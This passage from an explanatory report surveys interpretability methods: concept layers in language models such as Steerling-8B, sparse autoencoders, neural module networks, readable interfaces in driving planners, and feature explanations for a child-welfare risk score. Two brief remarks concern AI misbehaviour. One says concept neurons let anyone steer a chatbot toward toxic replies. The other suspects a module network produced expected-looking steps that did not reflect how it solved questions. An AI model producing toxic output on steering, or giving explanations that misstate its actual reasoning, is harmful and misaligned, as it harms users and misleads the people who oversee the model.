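Perplexity measures how badly another language model predicts the text, so lower is better. On Yelp it doubled, so the other model assigned each token about half the probability on average. Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant because incoherent text can reach a perplexity of about 500. Still, the concept model's text was less predictable than the ordinary model's on three of the four datasets.

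The team also built a chatbot with four concept neurons. Two detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and two make the reply harmless or toxic. The chatbot detected toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy, and steering worked 91% of the time. Anyone with access to the neurons can also steer it to produce toxic replies. In all of these models, the named concepts cover a text's topic, sentiment or toxicity, while the unnamed neurons supply most of the information needed to choose the words.

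### Steerling and its 33,000 named concepts

The company Guide Labs tried to name far more of the model. In *Steerling-8B* (2026), it announced a model it had trained from scratch, with eight billion parameters and about 33,000 labelled concepts. Steerling learns to fill in several hidden tokens at a time instead of predicting only the next one.

No list of concepts for general text existed at this scale, so Guide Labs made one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's June 2026 technical report, describes how a language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages and software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters. The company discarded incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then labelled about 11 billion passages for training.

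A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. If p_t is the model's probability that the concept is present at token t, its probability for the whole passage is

P = 1 − Π (1 − p_t).

For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, P is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64. Training compares P with the label, so the model has to learn which tokens express the concept without labels for individual tokens.

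The concept layer comes after the last ordinary layer and splits the final vector h into

h = k + u + e.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the labelled concepts, and u is a similar sum for about 100,000 concepts that the model forms without labels. The residual e is whatever the two sums miss. The score for a possible output token y is then

h · w_y = k · w_y + u · w_y + e · w_y,

where w_y is the token's own vector. Each concept's share can be calculated exactly. If a concept has an activation of 0.8 and its vector's product with w_y is 2.5, it adds 2.0 to the token's score.

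*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design with no residual, in which every prediction had to pass through the concepts. In later trials with smaller models, removing the residual reduced capability so much that the company kept the residual. With it, the layer splits the final vector into parts without restricting it, because e is defined as the remainder and the three parts always add up to the original h. Unless someone edits a concept, Steerling's output is the same as if the layer were absent.

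Guide Labs used training to keep the residual small, partly by randomly switching it off. It measures the result as

(|k · w_y| + |u · w_y|) / (|k · w_y| + |u · w_y| + |e · w_y|),

which averaged 0.876 in the final model. The company also reports that removing the residual from the trained model had little effect on several benchmarks. This is good evidence that the two sums carry most of the useful information. But the measure ignores cancellation. If the three parts contribute +10, −9 and +1, it gives 95%, although the residual supplies half of the total score of 2. It also counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction depends on names that people chose in advance.

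### What Guide Labs measured

Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B, 60.0% for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Training each of the other three models took at least twice as much computation. To test whether the concept layer lowers performance, Ismail and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it on the same data. The two versions had almost the same average scores on five benchmarks throughout training, and the gap did not grow with model size. The concept layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's parameters.

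To test the names, the company showed nine annotators lists of the words most typical of passages with a given label, for 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses, the annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing where each came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 or less for names of similar but different concepts. These results support the names as descriptions of the labelled text, but they don't show whether Steerling's own activations match the names.

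Most of the evidence about Steerling's concept activations comes from other models. Steerling detected labelled concepts with an AUC of 0.962. If those labels came from the labelling network, as the labels for the company's other tests did, the score measures agreement with a network that also makes mistakes. A language-model judge rated the relevance of that network's labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average. Another judge rated how well concept names matched the tokens that each concept made most likely, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.

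Steering gave mixed results. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Adding a concept raised a judge's score for its presence from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the score for text quality from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen did not compare steering with naming the concept in the prompt, but the technical report does so for an earlier version of the model. On scales from 0 to 2, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting (1.072 against 0.908) but produced much worse text (0.972 against 1.588). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered toward them.

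Guide Labs then trained Steerling to respond to added concepts. This raised the harmonic mean of the two scores from 1.020 to 1.148, close to the 1.156 that prompting achieved on the earlier version. The method adds a concept's vector at many layers before the concept layer, so its success is not evidence that the concept layer alone controls the text.

A forum comment on the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable while the concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The objection is too strong for the final step, where each concept adds a known amount to each token's score, but it is more persuasive for everything before that. In one of Guide Labs' examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends diversifying. The top concepts for a passage of the answer include "Risk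 and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". A reader can learn from these concepts what the passage is about, but not why the model gave that advice.

### Learning features first and naming them later

Naming a model's concepts in advance assumes that people can list the ones it needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a network's features to subatomic particles, which scientists had to propose and then discover. Searching for features after training assumes that people can understand the algorithms that successful networks learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture and argue that the search is hopeless if it is false.

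The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the internal vectors of a finished model. For a vector x, it computes

z = f(W₁x + b₁),

x̂ = W₂z + b₂.

The encoding step produces a long list z of feature activations, and f sets most of them to zero. The decoding step rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction for each active feature, multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

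|x − x̂|² + λ Σ |z_j|,

where the first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises total activation. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B, 32 times as many as the numbers in the original vector. The encoding therefore increases the dimension, but only between 80 and 320 features are active at a time.

Suppose x is (2, 1). The autoencoder can rebuild it exactly from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), with activations of 2 and 1, which total 3. If it also has a direction along (2, 1), it needs only one activation of about 2.24, so the penalty is lower. If many texts produce vectors along that line, training will tend to give the line its own feature. The loss doesn't refer to human meaning, so researchers can only hope that the most compact description is also one people can understand.

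At this point a feature is only a number in a list. To name it, researchers collect texts that activate it strongly and ask another language model to describe what the texts have in common. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and obtained descriptions such as "mentions of living rooms" from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Tests against probes and random directions

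Kantamneni and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders find a model's real concepts, their features should help detect those concepts in difficult conditions. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained simple probes on the internal vectors of Gemma-2-9B, and other probes on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose values differed most between the yes and no examples.

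A researcher who tries many methods will find some task on which each one wins, so the team tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the available methods improved results overall. For each task, they chose the best method on validation data, once with the probes available and once without, and compared the results on new data. With plentiful training data, the autoencoder probes were chosen for 14 tasks, but having them available slightly lowered the average AUC. They brought no average gain when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. They also did not beat ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

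The feature-based probes also did worse than ordinary probes on most of eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language. The feature descriptions helped explain why, showing for example that the probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a feature for scientific equipment. On two of the three tasks examined, keeping only the feature with the most relevant description raised the AUC, by 0.024 and 0.052. The descriptions were therefore useful for finding a fault, although an ordinary probe would have been the better detector.

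These results count against using autoencoders to detect something a researcher can already define and label. They are less informative about using autoencoders to discover features that nobody thought to look for, which a probe cannot do. For discovery, it matters whether the features are real.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial vectors made from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder captured 71% of the variation in the vectors. Yet three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%, so an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct data well using directions other than the true ones. The true directions that the autoencoders did recover were almost exclusively the most common ones.

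Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so the team compared normal autoencoders with versions in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variation captured | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

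The comparison shows that a good score on these tests is weak evidence that the language model itself uses a feature. It does not prove that autoencoder features are meaningless, because the partly random versions still learned something. One could turn each direction by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, and another had fixed directions but learned when to activate them. The result for automatic descriptions is the most troubling for anyone who wants named features, because a language model can write a convincing name for a largely arbitrary direction.

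### Choosing between the two approaches

A built-in vocabulary keeps the same names from one training run to the next, whereas autoencoders trained from different starting values find different features. But language models wrote most of the names in both approaches, and Steerling combines the two, since its 100,000 unlabelled concepts need names after training, like autoencoder features. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages.

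Features found after training can also reveal gaps in a fixed vocabulary. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine people who believe the Earth is flat and describe positions by their distance from the North and South Poles. They expect one distance to rise as the other falls. A traveller who goes deep underground gets closer to both poles, which these people can't explain without the concept of depth. Their method searches for autoencoder features that create this kind of contradiction between two named concepts. In simulations, it worked when the researchers compared concepts by their effect on the prediction, but not when they compared only the concepts' directions. People still have to work out what the missing concept is.

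Neither approach covers much of the computation. An autoencoder usually describes the vectors at one layer, and the model runs without it. Steerling's concept layer is part of the model, but billions of parameters come before it, and Guide Labs says the design doesn't make the whole model understandable. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept layers at several depths of a text classifier.

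Neither approach has been fully checked. People have compared Steerling's names with typical words and Sun and colleagues' names with highly activating texts, but no one in these studies had to predict what a model would write or find an error in it. Guide Labs could also use the random baseline from Korznikov and colleagues to see how close a partly random set of concept vectors would come to its score of 3.77 for matching names to tokens.

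Autoencoders take much less computing time to add. Each one for Gemma-2-2B took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, so covering all 26 layers would take roughly 300 processor-hours. Steerling's main training run took about 161,000 processor-hours, though any model of its size and training data would have needed most of them. Beyond ordinary training, Steerling requires labelling more than a trillion tokens of text, and training again if the vocabulary changes substantially. The concept layer should take up a smaller share of larger models, and Guide Labs estimates less than 1% of the parameters in a frontier model.

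As of December 2026, no leading model is publicly known to have a built-in layer of named concepts, though companies do not publish their full designs. Guide Labs describes such a model as feasible but does not claim that one exists. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on models that were leading at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, because the method requires access to a model's internal vectors but no change to how the model is built.

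## What modules pass to each other in picture question answering and self-driving cars

Steerling's concept layer is one part of a single large network. Many other systems consist of several networks with separate jobs, and engineers can decide what form of output each passes to the next. When a perception module gives a planning module a list of nearby cars and their speeds, people can read the list even though they can't follow the computation inside either module. But the list explains the system's behaviour only if the perception module fills it in correctly and the planning module relies on it. Researchers have studied the first condition in detail in networks that answer questions about pictures.

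### A question passed from module to module

A neural module network breaks a question about a picture into steps and gives each step to a module, a small network with a fixed job. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) describes a version whose modules pass each other attention maps. An attention map divides the picture into a grid and gives each cell a number, which is high where the module has located something. A map on a 14 by 14 grid has 196 numbers, which a person can see at a glance as a bright patch on the picture.

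Suppose a picture shows a blue sphere with a red cylinder to its left and a red cube to its right. The question is whether the cube is the same colour as the object left of the sphere. A controller, which is also a network, reads the question and chooses a module and some words for each step:

| Step | Module | Words | Maps it receives | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find | "cube" | none | Map of the cube |
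| 2 | Find | "sphere" | none | Map of the sphere |
| 3 | Transform | "left" | Sphere | Map of the cylinder |
| 4 | Compare | "same colour" | Cube, cylinder | "Yes" |

The system keeps the maps in a stack. Each module takes the maps it needs from the top and puts the map it produces back on top. In step 3, Transform replaces the map of the sphere with one of the cylinder, which leaves the two maps that Compare needs.

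Some modules are simple enough for a person to understand fully. And combines two maps by keeping the lower value in each cell, so a cell that scores 0.9 for "red" and 0.2 for "cube" gets 0.2. Find is harder to interpret because it multiplies learned features of the picture by a learned vector that represents the words. Compare receives learned features of the picture as well as two maps. It uses the maps to select features from the matching parts of the picture, so a person who sees the maps knows which parts Compare used but not what information it got from them.

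At each step, the system runs every module and averages the results, using weights that the controller sets. This lets an ordinary training algorithm adjust the choice of module gradually. After training, the controller typically put over 98% of the weight on one module, so a table like the one above is a fair but inexact summary of what the system does. When Hu and colleagues forced all the weight onto a single module, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.0%.

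### What people understood from the maps

Hu and colleagues compared their network with MAC, a more accurate model that also works in steps and produces attention maps. MAC uses the same general-purpose unit for every step, so its steps have no names. Both models answered questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects from the CLEVR benchmark.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at 200 examples from each model and rated how clearly they understood the steps, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In a second test, workers saw the steps but not the final answer and predicted whether the model had answered correctly. Half of these examples were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Hu and colleagues tested one version of their network trained on expert layouts, which give the right sequence of modules for each training question, and another that had worked out its own sequences.

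| Model | Clarity of steps | Successes and failures predicted | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% | 96.5% |
| Modular, own layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 98.9% |

People clearly preferred the modular network's explanations, perhaps partly because they were usually shorter than MAC's, which always took 12 steps. The prediction results are much weaker. Each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points, so only the modular network with its own layouts was clearly better than guessing, and its lead over MAC could be due to chance.

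The version with expert layouts had the clearest steps, yet workers were worst at predicting its success. Hu and colleagues suspect that it learned to produce the sequences experts would expect without solving the questions that way. If so, the steps were clear because they matched people's expectations rather than how the model worked.

Modules do not always reduce accuracy, although Hu and colleagues see a trade-off between accuracy and explanation in these results. They list an earlier modular network that reached 99.1% on CLEVR, slightly above MAC. It needed expert layouts and more specialised modules, with separate ones for finding a colour and finding a shape.

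### Whether the modules do what their names say

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked the modules' outputs directly. Their networks judged whether a sentence correctly described a pair of photographs. For "all the dogs are black", the program is

equal( count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])) ).

The program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks whether the numbers are equal. The researchers supplied the correct program for each sentence, so any fault had to lie in the modules. In one example, a basic network correctly answered that the sentence was false, although its find module had missed one of the dogs. The find module was apparently doing some of the filtering meant for the filter module.

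To measure such faults, experts drew boxes around the objects each module should have selected in 536 examples. The F1 score combines the share of a module's selections that were correct with the share of the correct objects it selected, and a perfect score is 1. The highest possible average here was 0.89, because the modules could choose only from boxes that another network had proposed.

| How the network counts | Sentences judged correctly | Module F1 |
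|---|---|---|
| A network that also receives picture features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Adding up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| A small network without picture features | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, with isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Same, with extra supervision | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The first network was almost as accurate as a similar model without modules, which scored 71.7%, but its find and filter modules rarely selected the right objects. Its counting module also received features of the picture, a side channel like those in concept bottleneck models, and could use them to find and filter objects itself. Training therefore did little to make the find and filter modules select correctly.

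Adding up probabilities removes the side channel, but many unlikely boxes can inflate the count. If the filter module gives 20 boxes a 5% chance each, the sum is one object, although the module probably found nothing. The small network in the third row avoids this by learning to ignore unlikely and overlapping boxes. It has fewer than 300 parameters and receives no features of the picture.

Information can also get into a module through the words it is given. The networks encode each word together with its neighbours, so the vector for "car" in "red car" may already include the colour, leaving filter nothing to do. In one example, find selected none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because its word vector meant something closer to "eating llamas". Subramanian and colleagues fixed this by blanking out the other words before encoding the one the module needed.

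The extra supervision came from a different set of pictures with marked objects. Before the main training, the find and filter modules were trained on questions such as "Are there any red cars?" and penalized for choosing the wrong boxes. Together with isolated words, this raised the F1 score from 0.28 to 0.47, still only about half of the possible maximum, and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The average score for finding dogs was 0.71, but for safety pins it was 0.05. The word "find" is therefore a more reliable description of what the module does when the object is common.

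Subramanian and colleagues found a smaller conflict between accuracy and faithfulness in networks that answer questions about written passages. Supervising some of the modules lowered a measure of error in the modules' outputs from 11.2 to 6.5 and made the answers slightly more accurate. In networks trained without correct programs, including a module that could extract an answer directly from the text raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5, but it also raised the modules' error from 6.9 to 9.5.

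The evidence is mixed on whether more faithful modules cope better with new kinds of questions. With pictures, the least faithful network tended to do best on programs unlike those in training. With text, the researchers trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested them on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised the test score from 32.3 to 78.3.

Engineers can also determine what a module's output means by making the next module an ordinary program. Jacovi, Hadash and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Gradient-Based Learning of Black-Box Function Interfaces*, trained a network to read images of handwritten digits and pass the digits to a program that adds them. The training data included only the sums, not labels for the individual digits. An ordinary program can't supply the signal needed to adjust the network's weights, so a second network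 imitated the program during training, and the real program replaced it afterwards. The first network learned to identify 98.6% of the digits correctly.

This works because the adding program accepts only digits and always adds them the same way. If the network misreads a seven as a four, the sum is wrong, and no later module can correct it. A person can check the digits against the images, although the network that reads them is as opaque as any other image classifier. Few tasks end in a calculation this simple, but driving software has long had a similar structure, with a planner that takes a list of objects as input.

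### From camera images to a list of objects

A conventional self-driving system has a perception module that locates other road users, a prediction module that estimates where they will go, and a planner that chooses a path. What passes from perception to planning can be a list of objects. Each entry might have ten numbers: three for position, three for size, and one each for heading, speed, acceleration and type of object. A list of fifty objects would then contain 500 numbers.

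The raw input contains 96,000 times as many numbers as the list. Eight cameras with two million pixels each, and three colour values per pixel, produce 48 million numbers for a single moment. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, a profile of the British developer Wayve, similarly reports that the company's model has to process tens of millions of numbers ten times a second.

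Five hundred numbers are still too many to read one by one, but people already understand their structure. An engineer can plot the objects on an overhead map, compare it with the video, and notice that a cyclist is missing. Fifty objects form 1,225 pairs, but the objects in most pairs are too far apart to affect each other.

The perception module can also pass on learned vectors. The system may still divide the scene into objects, but training determines what each object's vector contains. Some of the numbers in a pedestrian's vector might describe the position of the head and arms, which the ten values leave out. An end-to-end system uses one network to learn everything from sensor input to driving, with no human-defined interface.

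### Does it help to compute the scene explicitly?

In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) used video games to test whether a driving network benefits from explicit descriptions of the scene. In *Grand Theft Auto V*, they trained networks to imitate the game's autopilot in a city and on mountain trails. Some networks received only the camera image, while others also received maps of the distance, object type, motion and surface colour at each pixel.

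The networks completed roughly twice as many test routes when given correct maps from the game. Maps that a small network estimated from the image also helped, so the benefit didn't depend on information that a camera can't provide. Maps that gave distances and object types helped most.

The advantage came from performance in new places, since all versions succeeded at least 94% of the time on routes they had seen in training. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network with the same structure as the one that estimated the maps, but without teaching it what the maps should contain. This network needed about ten times as much training data to do as well in new areas.

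This is good evidence for teaching a network to compute distances and objects explicitly, but weaker evidence for replacing the image with them. The driving network received the maps in addition to the image, like the HIGGS network that received all 28 features. The network that estimated the maps also learned from many more labels, which may explain much of its advantage, as extra labels did for the knee X-ray models.

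### Object lists and cameras on the same routes

More recent comparisons use CARLA, an open driving simulator. Its main measure, the driving score, is the percentage of a route the car completes, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation. A car that completes 90% of a route with a factor of 0.8 scores 72.

*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a planner that receives a list of objects, with each object's class, speed, position, size and heading. The planner also receives the route, the speed limit and a simple map of the roads, which a network compresses into a single learned vector. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4, compared with 84 to 87 for the best models that used cameras or other sensors.

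The comparison favours the object list because the simulator supplied it without errors. A real car would have to produce the list from its sensors. The difference therefore reflects both the readable input and the perfect perception.

Within a month, a sensor-based model overtook it. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) report in *LEAD* that TransFuser v6, which passes learned vectors from perception to planning, scored 95 on Bench2Drive. So a planner does not need an object list, even a perfect one, to drive well in these tests.

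Object lists were still important in training. TransFuser v6 learned by imitating a hand-written, rule-based program that reads objects' exact positions and speeds from the simulator. The program could react to pedestrians the car's cameras couldn't see, which taught the network to brake for no visible reason. Nguyen and colleagues removed unseen objects from the program's list and made it drive more cautiously where sensor readings would be uncertain. The program drove as well as before, but the score of a network that imitated it rose from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive and from 22.5 to 34.1 on longer routes.

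Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, ran eight planners in the same version of CARLA. They tested the planners on whole routes, up to about two kilometres long, and in individual traffic situations such as a junction or an obstacle.

| Planner | Input | Whole routes | Individual situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | Objects and map | 75.1 | 53.0 |
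| CaRL | Objects and map, drawn from above | 74.4 | 42.8 |
| PDM-Lite (hand-written rules) | Objects and map | 72.0 | 53.1 |
| TF++ | Camera and lidar | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Objects and map | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| InterFuser | Cameras and lidar | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| TCP | Camera | 21.9 | 14.7 |
| MTR+MPC | Objects and map | 20.4 | 30.4 |

The planners that received objects from the simulator took the top three places on whole routes, while TF++, an earlier relative of TransFuser v6, did best in individual situations. Atasever and colleagues suggest that perfect information helps more on whole routes because small errors in perception and control accumulate over a long drive.

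That explanation is plausible, but most of the gap comes from Longest6, one of the four sets of routes. On it, TF++ completed only 4.6% of the distance and scored 2.5, while PlanT 2.0 scored 70.6. Without that set, TF++ averages 70.6 and PlanT 2.0 averages 76.6, so the gap shrinks from 21.5 points to 6. Nguyen and colleagues obtained 22.5 from a version of TF++ on an updated form of the same routes, so the score of 2.5 may partly reflect how this test was set up.

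Two planners in the lower half of the table also received exact objects and maps, but a readable input can't make up for a poor planner. Both use models trained on other datasets, with different maps and traffic, and one often broke traffic rules because its controller didn't include all the rules. None of the eight handled obstacles well, and the best average in that category was 35.9.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the interface. To do that, researchers would have to give two planners the same sensors and training data, but pass only a list of detected objects to one and learned vectors to the other.

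### Finding faults by editing the list

The strongest argument for an object list is that engineers can change one entry and see what the planner does. Moving a construction site in PlanT 2.0's input takes changing a few numbers, whereas moving it in sensor data requires repainting the camera image and making the same change in the lidar data. The model is also small enough to train in about six hours on two graphics processors, so researchers can repeat such experiments with little compute.

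Gerstenecker and colleagues started with a scene in which the planner correctly steered around a construction site in its lane. When they moved the site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved. When they put the site back and deleted the traffic cones behind the warning sign, the planner no longer avoided the sign. It had learned to respond to cones rather than an obstacle's position, because construction sites in the training data always had the same arrangement.

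In another test, they rotated the car while oncoming traffic blocked the other lane. At 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The program that PlanT 2.0 imitates begins to turn only when the road is clear, so the planner had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign that it could go.

These faults would have been hard to find from the driving score, which was the highest yet for a learned planner on this benchmark. Gerstenecker and colleagues think sensor-based models probably have similar faults, since they learn from the same kind of data. The planner is a transformer, and it remained opaque even though its input was a readable list. The team learned about it only by changing that input and observing the result.

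Developers have also tried readable interfaces in a real car. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a system that the developer Motional built with MIT researchers and published in *Nature*. The system translates a planning network's internal state into concepts such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" and "Close to Cyclist", and the final decision depends only on these concepts. A display shows the active concepts to the person in the driver's seat. In tests against leading planners, driving performance differed by less than 1%.

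During one drive, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car kept stopping after the team removed it. The display showed a "stopped vehicle" that did not exist, which helped the team find and fix the fault. In another test, the car stopped correctly for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not responding to the cyclist, so the operator became more careful. Later analysis showed that a backup safety system had applied the brakes, although anyone watching only the car would have concluded that the planner worked.

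Tomov, who works for Motional, calls these explanations causally faithful because the concepts determine what the car does. That is true of the final step, though leakage may still affect the concept scores. The tests used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, so there were more faults to find than in a finished product.

### What an object list leaves out

PlanT 2.0 also shows what can go wrong when a list is incomplete. On some rural roads in CARLA, oncoming cars cross slightly into the self-driving car's lane while a fence runs along the other side. The program with hand-written rules takes the fence into account. PlanT 2.0's list contains no fences, and its road map has cells half a metre wide, too coarse to show one, so the car hit the fence repeatedly. Adding every fence, kerb and pole would help, but the amount of computation the planner needs grows with the square of the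 number of objects. A list complete enough for every road would also be harder for people to read.

Learned interfaces can also be too narrow. The earlier version of TransFuser passed its plan through a module with only 64 internal numbers before setting the path. Nguyen and colleagues removed this module and let the planner combine the destination with the scene earlier, which raised the Bench2Drive score from 84.9 to 87.3. The earlier version's lower score came from the interface's design and was unrelated to whether people could read it.

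Atasever and colleagues note that errors also accumulate in a modular system, because each module works from the previous one's output. If perception leaves a pedestrian off the list, the planner cannot recover that information from the image. Small errors can matter too. Suppose a car is 42 metres away and the list gives its speed as 10 metres per second. The planner calculates that it has 4.2 seconds to turn across the car's path. If the true speed is 14 metres per second, it has only 3 seconds, and a turn that takes 3.5 seconds ends in a collision.

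The list in this example gives a speed but not how reliable it is. Engineers could add a margin of error to each value, or make the planner more cautious, as Nguyen and colleagues did when they enlarged the boxes around oncoming vehicles. Learned vectors could carry such information without anyone planning for it, and if engineers train the whole system together, the perception module can learn which errors matter most for driving. But joint training may also change what the vectors mean, as it did for concept scores.

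### What Waymo, Wayve and Tesla pass to their planners

Companies have moved away from planners that depend only on hand-designed lists of variables. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* recounts that in early systems, a programmer decided which facts to record about each vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether it was signalling. Such lists again face the problem of completeness. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of Waymo, which operates driverless cars, told the newsletter that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

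Waymo now combines learned and readable interfaces. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a module that combines camera, lidar and radar data, and a vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes. Both pass learned vectors to a third module, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. Engineers train all three together. The system also outputs explicit descriptions of objects, their attributes and the road layout. A diagram of the system in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) labels the sensor module's output as objects and sensor embeddings, and the vision-language model's output as embeddings, meanings, reasons and text.

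The vision-language model might, for example, warn that a vehicle ahead is on fire. If the lane beside it were clear, a list of positions and speeds would give the planner no reason to turn around. A field for "on fire" would solve this case, but an engineer would have to think of it in advance.

Waymo says it uses the explicit descriptions to check a proposed path while the car is driving, run simulations efficiently, and judge how well the system drove. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject it. To reject a path that would pass through a space a pedestrian occupies, the layer doesn't need information about why the planner chose that path.

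The same post calls the old collection of specialised modules "modular spaghetti" that becomes impossible to maintain, and argues for letting data determine what is relevant. But it also warns that when one network turns pixels directly into steering, nobody can easily understand its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the largest models make things up, and a car on the road can't reload a bad answer.

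Wayve has instead trained a single network for the whole driving task from the start. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, contrasts this with the classical approach, in which engineers divide driving into perception, planning, mapping and control and build most of each part by hand. Wayve argues that its approach adapts more easily to new cities. Tesla later switched to a single network too. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the explicit modular approach had been much easier to debug, but that the company had found it very difficult to write human values into code.

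Even these systems produce some readable output. The journalist Norihiko Shirouzu reports that Wayve's network draws a safety map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths, though the reasons for its decisions are harder to determine than in older, hand-coded systems. Understanding AI points out that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", which the company has not explained in detail. The newsletter suggests that both sides may exaggerate their differences, partly because Wayve and Tesla have told investors that their approach is radically new.

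The companies' claims are hard to compare because their public descriptions include few controlled tests. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but this result reflects the whole system, including its sensors, maps and testing, so it does not show how much the explicit objects contribute.

The clearest practical benefit of those objects is that engineers can test the sensor module separately. If they know what was in a scene, they can check whether the module found every pedestrian and cone, and repeat the check after each update without driving anywhere. An end-to-end network without such an output has to be judged by how it drives, and a near miss may have many possible causes. But a correct object list does not prove that Waymo's planner used it, because the planner also receives the learned vectors. If the car brakes suddenly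 on an empty road and the list shows nothing ahead, engineers have to look for the reason in the unlabeled numbers of those vectors.

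## What people can do with named features in child welfare and apartment pricing

Engineers who test a driving planner know what each entry in its object list means. But many people who act on a model's output did not help build it, and its features may mean little to them. The most detailed field evidence on this comes from social workers who screen reports of child abuse. In the largest controlled experiments, people estimated apartment prices.

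### A risk score made from 461 factors

US child protection agencies received 4.3 million referrals about possible abuse in 2018. They investigated 56% of them and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those investigations. Small teams of screeners decide which referrals to pursue, usually after five to ten minutes on each case. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 screeners and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model to help with these decisions.

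The model is a linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Its 461 features include the ages of the child and parents, past referrals and court cases. The model estimates how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years and converts the result to a score from 1 to 20. When three teams tried the score on past referrals, they tended to ignore it if it contradicted their own judgment. One team wished it knew where the score came from, even though textbooks often count linear regressions as readable.

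The researchers then built several displays to explain the score and tested them on 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists. The most popular display listed how much each feature raised or lowered the child's score. Screeners called it helpful in 91.8% of their case reviews, while nobody chose a ranking of the features' general importance as helpful.

The list also included features that made no sense to screeners. One noticed that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered a child's score, "which I can't imagine is protective." Perhaps the agency has incomplete records for families it has rarely dealt with, and such families tend to be at lower risk. A screener with a few minutes for the case has no way to check this guess.

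Other problems came from how the model stored its features. For a linear model, the Shapley formula reduces to

contribution of feature j = w_j (x_j − a_j),

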